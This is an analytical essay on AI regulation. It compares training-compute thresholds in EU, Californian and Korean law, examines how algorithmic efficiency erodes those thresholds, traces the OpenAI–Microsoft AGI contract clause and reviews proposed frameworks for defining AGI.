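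The number of AI-related laws a country has passed also doesn't show whether it regulates general-purpose AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts the AI-related laws that G20 countries passed between 2016 and 2025. The United States passed 25, South Korea 17, France and Japan 10 each, Brazil 3 and China 1. Yet Schwab and colleagues found no binding national law on general-purpose AI in France or Japan, and found more binding provisions in Brazil than anywhere else outside the EU. China's count is probably low because of the counting method, since the *AI Index* also lists mandatory labelling rules for AI-generated content that Chinese regulators issued in 2025.

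The count starts with automated searches of legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026). Each law counts once, so South Korea's entire Framework Act adds as much to the total as a law with one paragraph about AI. Both publishers warn that the number of laws does not measure the laws' importance.

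Bills are worse still. American state legislators introduced over 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and over 800 in 2026 by 20 March, a volume that Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) calls remarkable. *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* examined what was behind the 2025 figure. About 40% of the bills did not really seem to be about AI. About 90% of the rest imposed no specific requirements on AI developers, and roughly 80% of proposed state bills never become law. If those shares are independent of one another, the arithmetic is:

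1,000 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 12

Twelve laws is a rough figure, but it is a long way from a thousand.

Counts differ even when they include only enacted laws. Stanford HAI found 150 state laws in 2025 whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", while the Consumer Federation of America (2025) had already counted 219 by September. Some enacted laws are also not regulation in the usual sense. *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the United States* found that approved bills often set up commissions and study groups or update training programmes.

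*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) argues for a common taxonomy of AI regulation, so that laws can be compared even as governments change them. A taxonomy would help, but it would not make the rules themselves comparable. In the twenty jurisdictions, four sets of rules address the loss of control over AI. Emirati ethics principles rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a real-time kill switch. India calls for human approval of critical autonomous actions, and under the EU's code of practice, developers commit not to proceed in certain circumstances. No two of these share a threshold or a trigger, though a taxonomy would put all four under one heading.

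### How far to trust the mapping

The EU addresses all six dimensions of generality, and Australia is next with five. Schwab and colleagues derived the dimensions partly from the AI Act, so the EU was likely to do well. They acknowledge this and say they tried to offset it by accepting definitions of narrower classes, such as generative AI, and by setting a lower bar for systemic risk than the EU does. A framework based on Japanese procurement rules would probably have found gaps in the EU's coverage.

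The team also warns against generalising from the sample, which it picked by hand, partly for regional spread and partly for the languages its members could read. Even so, none of them was proficient in Korean, German, Hebrew or Arabic, so they relied on AI translation and outside experts for some documents. This matters most for South Korea, because so many of the comparisons depend on how its law is read.

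A language model also helped to produce 471 of the 587 provision records. The researchers sensibly checked every field against the original text. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which used language models to classify about 1,000 mostly American documents, found that the models tended to report coverage wherever a document used governance language.

Schwab and colleagues ran one sensitivity check. They worried that they had found rules to focus on outputs and uses instead of models only because they included instruments that define only generative AI. They therefore repeated the main analysis without these twelve instruments, which contain 12% of the provisions.

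They report that the pattern "still holds, and sharpens", but also that the remaining rules shift towards models. "Sharpens" is an odd word for that shift, which is what one would expect if the admission rule had produced a little of the pattern. The finding about missing definitions does get stronger, because without the twelve, only 30 of 89 instruments define their class, or 34% instead of 42%.

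### Whether to fix domestic law first

Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close many gaps at home before they agree internationally on which AI capabilities to prohibit. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. More than half of the 127 prohibitions specify no way of detecting a breach. Of the 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, three state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

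A legislature can fix any of these without a treaty. A financial free zone in Dubai did something similar in 2026, when it added a certification scheme to restrictions it had imposed in 2023.

This is persuasive up to a point, since waiting for a treaty is a poor reason to leave a ban unenforced. But the paper also argues that tighter, internationally usable definitions would do more for convergence than any single further instrument, and the two recommendations can conflict. If twenty governments each attach deadlines and penalties to their existing definitions, they will have more reason to keep them. Revising the definitions first would avoid this, but it would be slower.

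Domestic fixes in these twenty jurisdictions would also have little effect on the laboratories that train the most capable models, because the sample excludes jurisdictions that host one. The fixes could still influence what those companies must show before selling there.

### The missing military programmes

Schwab and colleagues exclude defence and national security from the mapping for two reasons. First, civilian AI laws often exempt these fields. The AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes. South Korea's Framework Act has a similar exemption and leaves the details to a presidential decree. Second, the rules that apply instead are often unpublished, so a researcher who finds none cannot tell whether any exist.

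That is a reasonable choice for a study of civilian law, but it leaves a monitor with the same gap as the defence exclusion in the Council of Europe's convention. A defence ministry could train a model that fits all six dimensions in its own data centre and for its own use, and a monitor who relied on civilian filings would not know about it. A government might also be tempted to move a sensitive project from a university to the army to gain the exemption.

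For the same reason, a confirmed absence is not evidence about military rules. South Africa's row is empty because the researchers found no civilian provisions there, and the position of its armed forces is unknown. A shared definition for international monitoring would therefore need to describe the technology separately from the civilian exemptions, so that governments could at least agree on what a military programme is before debating whether anyone may inspect it.

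## Training-compute thresholds in European, American and Korean law

Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold, set as an amount of training compute, to help decide which models their rules cover. California and New York, which were outside the mapping, also use training-compute thresholds, and Illinois has passed a similar law.

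Lawmakers like this measure partly because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, since chips and electricity have to be reserved long before training ends. The model's abilities can only be tested later. California's SB 53 can therefore cover a company before training is finished. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to meet the law's threshold.

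A count of training operations is also easier to argue about in court than a phrase like "significant generality", and for years it corresponded fairly well to a model's ability. Models trained with more computation predicted text better, and the improvement was regular enough for developers to forecast. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) nonetheless describes training compute as "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". Compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, which is a rough guide to how much harm it might cause. The paper still describes compute as useful for regulation because it is relatively easy to measure.

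### Estimating a training run

The usual estimate of training compute is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's rated speed, the running time and the utilisation (the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve). At 40% utilisation, 32,000 H100s take about 90 days to perform 10^26 operations.

The developer can read all four quantities from its own records, but an outsider has to guess some of them. Suppose an analyst knows that a site has 32,000 H100s, but can only estimate utilisation at 30–50% and the length of the run at 60–120 days. The compute estimate then ranges from 5 × 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^26, which includes California's threshold. In practice the analyst may not know the number of chips either.

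Another method starts from the model instead of the building:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

A token is a word or part of a word. The factor of 6 reflects the roughly two operations per parameter that each token requires to make a prediction, plus about four more to work out the corrections. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these "active" parameters count. The formula covers the main training run, so an analyst has to add post-training separately.

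Outside estimates of training compute also depend on the number format. An H100 is rated for about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" without distinguishing between formats. An outsider who assumes the wrong format could therefore be off by a factor of about two, even with perfect information about the site.

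### The thresholds compared

| Rule | Threshold | Does post-training count? | Does revenue or designation matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 | Yes | The Commission can designate other models |
| European Commission's guidelines, general-purpose models | More than 10^23, as an indication | Yes | No, but the model must generate language, images or video |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Yes | Revenue above $500 million brings further duties |
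| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Probably | Revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably more than 10^26 | Probably | Large developers need audits |
| South Korea, 2026 decree | At least 10^26 | Probably, because the count is cumulative | The government can designate models |

The entries marked "probably" for New York and Illinois are based on the assumption that these states kept California's wording. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as the inspiration for both states' laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

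The EU's 10^25 figure creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it, or of learning that it will, and may then argue that the model does not carry such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure, and it can change the figure without new legislation. The Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23, as a rule of thumb for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took more computation than that.

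California has two tiers of obligations. Any frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Legislators raised the revenue figure and dropped a requirement for independent audits to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement that will start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

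The laws also differ on whose computation counts. Suppose a start-up takes a freely available model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and trains it a little further. California counts the original run towards the model's total, but the start-up does not seem to be a frontier developer, because the definition also considers how much computing power the company itself used. Under the Commission's approach, the start-up normally becomes the provider of a new model if the extra training took more than a third of the original computation.

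The AI Act and SB 53 also differ on synthetic data, meaning training examples that another model generates. The AI Act's preamble includes the computation used to generate this data, while SB 53 mentions only the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications". A developer that shifted work from training to data generation could therefore lower its compute total under SB 53 but not under the AI Act.

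### How quickly a fixed number drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, for instance through better data or better model designs. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If so, an ability that once required 10^26 operations will require this many after *t* years:

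10^26 / 6^*t*

The last column below shows how many H100s could do the work in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| Time elapsed | Operations needed | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| About 15 months | 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. On these figures, by December 2026 a developer could use about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train a model as capable as one that required 10^26 when the law was enacted. The law's unchanged threshold had become about eight times more permissive.

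The sixfold rate is an average and may be too high or too low. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help large training runs more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A small laboratory would then gain less than the table suggests. Recent progress may also be faster than the average. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a METR estimate that OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025. More computation may account for some of that, and tests of the finished models have not shown the same acceleration.

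How a legislature should respond to drift depends on the threshold's purpose. If the threshold marks a level of danger, it should fall every year, even though this brings in smaller and smaller developers. If it is meant to identify the leading companies, it should follow the amount of compute those companies use. California's legislators mostly wanted to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies, but they acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

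SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether "parties other than the frontier developer" can verify the result. The last criterion is unusual in a domestic law, and foreign monitors need a definition that meets it. The department can only recommend changes, so the threshold stays at 10^26 unless the legislature changes it.

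### Most Claude models fall below the American line

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, which put them below the threshold. They included some models that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X that people often overestimate the training compute of its models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). California also counts post-training, so the models fall below its threshold too.

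This does not exempt Anthropic from SB 53. "Most" allows for the possibility that its largest models exceed the threshold, and one such model is enough to make the company a frontier developer. But several duties apply only to frontier models. SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however capable the model is. If that model causes a critical safety incident, the law encourages but does not require Anthropic to report it.

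The law's reach could shrink further. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations on a single run. Such a company would not count as a frontier developer under California's law, whatever its revenue. Since June 2026, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. If the sixfold estimate is right, this would roughly restore the level of ability that California's threshold represented when it became law, but only for a few months.

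The disclosure is at least as awkward for outside analysts. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN's post, had estimated that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, based partly on the price of running them. After Anthropic's announcement, Nesov lowered the guess for active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion, and the guess for training text from 120 tokens per parameter to 60. The formula for estimating operations from a model's size shows what this does:

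- before: 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion tokens ≈ 3.0 × 10^26
- after: 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion tokens ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

Both sets of guesses are plausible to an outsider, but they put the same models on opposite sides of the legal threshold. Nesov had to wait for the developer's own figures to choose between them.

Schwab and colleagues used published estimates of this kind to class France and Canada as having no frontier developer. That classification is probably still right, but the basis for it is now weak because a developer can be at the frontier with less than 10^26 operations of training compute. An intelligence analyst who used the same test to dismiss a foreign laboratory could make a more serious mistake.

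Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as for the final training run. A monitor might therefore learn more from a developer's total computing capacity than from the size of any one run. Capacity is easier to estimate from outside, and a developer cannot reduce it by dividing the work differently. But the same chips also serve customers, so a large total may reflect a popular product rather than an ambitious research programme. Proposed treaties to limit chips and computation face the same problem.

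### The case for keeping a compute threshold

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the main defence of these numbers in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that regulators should use training compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, then use evaluations and risk assessments to decide what precautions a model needs. They concede that compute is an imperfect proxy and recommend updating thresholds over time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise warns against using a compute figure directly in high-stakes decisions.

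This answers the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, since a large model that turns out to be safe has only undergone an unnecessary evaluation. It does not help with a dangerous model below the threshold, which never reaches the second stage because nobody is required to examine it. Drift causes dangerous models to be missed in this way, so a filter should be set low. The EU's arrangement, which has a lower threshold and lets the provider contest the classification, fits this argument better than the American one.

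Heim and Koessler also discuss "effective compute", which adjusts the count for algorithmic progress. On the sixfold estimate, a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations in December 2026 would count as about 10^26 operations at September 2025 efficiency. This would stop the drift in principle. But a regulator would need to know how efficient each developer's methods are, and companies guard that information closely. Davidson's point about scale also means that one multiplier would not suit every run. As a result, only the developer could calculate the adjusted count, whereas anyone could check the unadjusted one.

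### Capabilities, companies and designation

Laws could instead regulate models by what they can do. SB 53 does this in part for models above its compute threshold, since large developers must explain how they decide whether a frontier model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Using capability tests to decide whether the law applies at all has two drawbacks: someone has to build the model before anyone can test it, and people may dispute how to score the results.

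OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure that comes slightly earlier. AI companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the reinforcement-learning stage. They would not go below a given loss until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan wrote the post in reply to this proposal, objecting that pretraining loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

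According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and its o3 had a loss of 0.902, but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index of capabilities, by 149 to 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Kaplan also worries that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. A compute threshold that counts post-training avoids the problem seen with GPT-4.5 and o3, since reinforcement learning adds to the total.

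A company-level trigger depends on characteristics of the developer instead of the model. The $500 million revenue test is the simplest version. Better algorithms do not make it less effective, and public accounts often show whether a company meets it. But it can miss a laboratory that raises billions of dollars and trains a powerful model before it sells anything. In California, the revenue test also applies only to companies that have already passed the compute threshold, so it narrows the law's scope and cannot make up for a compute threshold that is too high.

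A proposed Californian ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* on the California Attorney General's website, has a broader list of company-level tests:

- a valuation above $10 billion, if AI accounts for a substantial part of the company's value or operations;
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development;
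- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products or services;
- training with more than 10^26 operations, or a figure that a new commission sets;
- more than 500 employees working on AI.

The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) explains that a company would also have to do substantial AI research in the state and control systems above a capability threshold defined by the commission. Together, the criteria would cover a rich laboratory with no product, which SB 53's revenue test misses, but would still leave out a small company with an exceptionally efficient method.

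California's governor has suggested dropping the size limit for some duties. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Such a cap would depend on an activity rather than on size, so drift would not affect it directly. However, the activity takes place inside a company, so monitoring it would require someone on the inside.

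Designation is the most flexible trigger, because an authority can name a model that no formula covers. The EU and South Korea both combine it with a compute threshold, which seems sensible, since the threshold brings most large models to the authority's attention and designation can cover exceptions. But EU officials cannot demand information from a foreign defence ministry, and the ministry's laboratory may have no valuation, investors or revenue. Of the six tests in the ballot measure, only spending, computation and staff numbers could be applied to such a laboratory, and all three may be secret.

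## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft required someone to decide whether a model was AGI, which none of the laws with compute thresholds does. Microsoft financed OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but OpenAI excluded AGI from those rights. Billions of dollars came to depend on the definition of AGI, and the companies changed the arrangement several times before they made the payments independent of that definition.

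They published only parts of the terms, so the evidence is better for some versions than for others.

| Version | Who decided | What counted as AGI | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's board | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's website, and a contract that became public in 2026 |
| 2023 | Probably still the board | The same, plus the ability to earn about $100 billion for early investors | Press reports about undisclosed documents |
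| October 2025 | OpenAI declared, a panel verified | Unpublished | Company announcement |
| February 2026 | As in October | "Unchanged", still unpublished | Joint statement |
| April 2026 | Nobody, for the payments | Irrelevant to the payments | Company announcement |

### The charter's definition, with OpenAI's board as judge

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is hard to measure because "most" could refer to occupations, hours worked or wages, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. A system that did all desk work but could not lay bricks or wash a patient might meet the definition on some readings but not others. The threshold can also change over time, because work that machines do cheaply may stop being economically valuable.

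The charter's vague wording matters because a commitment depends on it. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It left the details to case-by-case agreements.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The post described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one person. This differs from the charter's definition, which a system could meet by being slightly better than people at bookkeeping, driving and thousands of other ordinary jobs, without being a world expert in anything.

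The contract used the charter's wording. Outsiders could confirm this only when the 36-page document became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as The Verge reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

OpenAI's nonprofit board could decide when the company had attained AGI, according to a page on OpenAI's website that VentureBeat quoted in 2023. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not apply to AGI. The quoted passage did not mention any test or type of evidence that the board had to use. The technology writer M.G. Siegler adds that the board had to consult Microsoft, and calls the arrangement a huge conflict of interest.

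An early declaration would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable system or sell it to someone else, while a late one would have extended Microsoft's access. At first the timing mattered little, because OpenAI could withhold a system without calling it AGI. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. The declaration became more important as Microsoft's rights grew. By 2025, Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology until 2030 and had built products such as its Copilot assistants on it. The Information described a declaration by the board as the only risk to that access.

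Accounts differ on why Microsoft accepted the clause. According to The Information, its executives had few reservations because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (Jin, 2025) reports that some executives thought the clause arbitrary and unenforceable, but that chief executive Satya Nadella agreed to it because Microsoft was so far behind in AI. Both accounts may be true of different people. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI", according to pre-deal emails quoted by GeekWire.

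### A definition worth about $100 billion

In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial test for AGI. According to the passage quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that Microsoft and the other early backers could claim. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given investors.

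The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the charter's test about work, so the common summary "AGI means $100 billion in profit" is not quite accurate. The reported wording also referred to an ability to generate profits, which is a forecast and much harder for accountants to check than past profits. The companies have not published this agreement, so it is unclear how the board would have shown that a system had this ability.

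The test favoured Microsoft, which invested another $10 billion in 2023. Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI could plausibly pay its early investors everything they were due. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so its board would have found it hard to justify declaring AGI early. OpenAI got the investment and could still hope to end Microsoft's access eventually.

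The $100 billion earnings threshold makes sense as a way to protect an investor, but it fails as a measure of ability. A company could earn that much from advertising in a popular but mediocre chatbot, while a system that did brilliant research inside a laboratory might never earn anything.

The sum may not even have been fixed. In May 2026, the Musk trial brought out a memo from January 2023 in which Microsoft's president projected a $92 billion return on its total investment of $13 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports the same target. According to GeekWire, a footnote in the memo showed the return rising by 20% a year from 2025. After four such increases it would be:

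$92 billion × 1.2^4 ≈ $191 billion

If the profit test used the same formula, a system that barely qualified as AGI in 2024 would fall far short in 2028 with the same abilities.

### A panel without a published test

By 2025 neither company seemed to believe that AGI would arrive at a single moment, although their contract depended on one. The Decoder quotes Nadella calling claims to an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking". It also quotes a March 2025 post in which OpenAI described the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

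OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company, and the clause also became an obstacle to that plan. Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* describes relations so strained that OpenAI was reportedly considering an antitrust suit. Microsoft was not allowed to develop AGI on its own, so a declaration of AGI could have cut it off from OpenAI's best models before it had any of its own. According to Jin, Microsoft wanted either to remove the clause or to keep its access after AGI.

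It got the continued access. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published on 28 October, Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI. Microsoft could also pursue AGI by itself or with others. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Several things still depended on the outcome:

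- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its position as the only cloud provider for OpenAI's programming interface, would last until AGI.

OpenAI therefore still had a strong reason to want AGI verified early. The revenue share was 20%, according to Fortune (2026). If OpenAI took in $50 billion in a year, verification one year earlier would save it $10 billion. Microsoft would lose that income, although its stake of about 27% in OpenAI would offset part of the loss.

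Microsoft had one reason to want AGI declared sooner. If it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before the declaration, its models would be subject to compute thresholds until a panel decided that the restriction had ended. OpenAI described these thresholds as far above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.

The announcement did not name the panel's members, or say who would choose them or what test they would apply. Siegler asks how a panel could define AGI when the rest of the world, including these companies, cannot, but arbitrators often settle disputes over vague terms, and outside experts were clearly better judges than OpenAI's board. Without a published test, though, the result could depend on which experts were chosen. Labour economists might look for effects on employment, while computer scientists might be satisfied with test scores. On the day of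 the announcement, Altman said that a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 was more useful than trying "to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI", as The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports.

The panel also could act only after OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. It could reject a premature claim, but it had no published power to find that OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it. This limit was reasonable between these two companies, because OpenAI was the one with a motive to declare too early.

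### Dates and a cap

On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the "AGI definition and processes are unchanged". Outsiders could learn very little from this, since the companies had not published the definition. The statement was also slightly puzzling because, according to GeekWire, the 2025 restructuring had removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. If the contract still defined AGI by the maximum profits that investors could receive, Microsoft's share of that maximum no longer existed. The companies may have already dropped the financial test or written in a fixed sum, but this was not clear from the statement.

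The question mostly stopped mattering two months later, when OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment on 27 April. OpenAI would pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive, and Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share. Microsoft published the same terms.

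The announcement never mentions AGI. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applies, and Fortune reports that the companies removed the line that would have halted payments. Both are almost certainly right about the payments. But the announcement also does not mention the panel or Microsoft's rights to research methods, so a finding of AGI could still have some role.

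For the payments, at least, nobody has to judge a machine any more. OpenAI gave up the chance to end them early but gained a limit on the total. This was worth having, because the October terms had given no final date for the revenue share if the panel never verified AGI. GeekWire cites a report by The Information that the cap is $38 billion. At 20%, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion of revenue:

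$38 billion / 0.2 = $190 billion

Microsoft lost its exclusive licence but gained a predictable income. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that the company was also becoming less dependent on OpenAI and had its own frontier models by June. When talk of an "AGI era" began in September 2026, the revenue share no longer depended on whether AGI had been achieved.

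No court had to interpret the old definition either. The Musk trial made the 2019 wording public, but The Information reported that the judge told jurors it was not a technical case and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

### What carries over to agreements between states

The two companies could give up the AGI trigger because a date and a maximum sum were enough to settle how long Microsoft would share in OpenAI's success. Some international agreements have similar aims. If rich countries promised to share AI revenue or computing capacity with poorer ones, they would do better to specify dates and amounts than to wait for someone to recognise AGI.

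A treaty against dangerous AI is different because it concerns what the technology can do. A ban that expires in 2030 still needs to describe what it bans until then, and a system could become dangerous before that date. A limit on chips or training compute may be the nearest substitute, but it would have the same problems of drift already seen in domestic law. A profit test would be even worse because it could not cover a defence laboratory, which makes no profit.

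A treaty would also reverse the incentives. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, so a panel that checked its declarations was a sensible safeguard. A government would gain by staying silent if declaring a dangerous system meant it had to stop the project or admit inspectors. A panel that could act only after a declaration would then never review the project. Inspectors would need the power to open an inquiry themselves or at another state's request. Rivals would have reasons to abuse such requests, so the treaty would also have to specify what evidence justifies one.

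States would also find it harder to fix a bad definition. OpenAI and Microsoft had a shared commercial interest and could renegotiate repeatedly in private, but dozens of governments would have to agree on an amendment and perhaps ratify it, and a government that benefited from the ambiguity could refuse. An unpublished test would be particularly unsuitable, because a state cannot show that it complies with a standard it has not seen.

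AI companies may soon face the same problem among themselves. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each further step. A date and a cap on payments could not enforce such limits. The laboratories would have to agree on how to measure a model's ability and who measures it.

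## Attempts to score AGI and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI and Microsoft never published a test for AGI, but researchers have proposed several. Two of the resulting definitions are detailed enough for an outsider to apply, at least roughly. Both are based mainly on what a system can do and much less on how it works, so they could cover systems from an alternative AI programme as well as language models.

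### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions in *Levels of AGI* before writing their own. They decided that a definition should concern capabilities instead of internal processes, and should not require physical abilities or deployment. Their definition can therefore apply to a model that has never been used outside the laboratory.

The framework separates performance from generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an example of narrow AI at Level 4. The 2023 version of ChatGPT was general but not very good at most tasks.

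| Level | Performance compared with people |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared only with that of literate, fluent adults. A general system qualifies for a level by performing at that level on most cognitive tasks, which must include learning new skills. Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of 2023 at Level 1 because they were competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks.

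The levels help explain why people who agree on the facts can disagree about AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which amounts to accepting Level 1 as AGI. Morris and colleagues think most older definitions correspond to Level 2 and the one in OpenAI's charter to Level 4.

But they did not supply the tasks, and they concede that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set. "Most" is also as vague here as it is in OpenAI's charter. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five grades of generality instead. A monitor would probably want the grades, since otherwise a system competent at 55% of tasks would have the same label as one competent at 95%.

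Google DeepMind returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* divides cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, learning, memory and social cognition. It proposes giving people and AI systems the same tasks under the same conditions, then reporting where a system falls in the human range for each faculty.

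Their comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, which is easier to beat than a group of skilled adults. They set no pass mark and say that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny. Several of the faculties do not have good tests yet.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

The other definition gives every system a percentage score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It identifies these abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together in people. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

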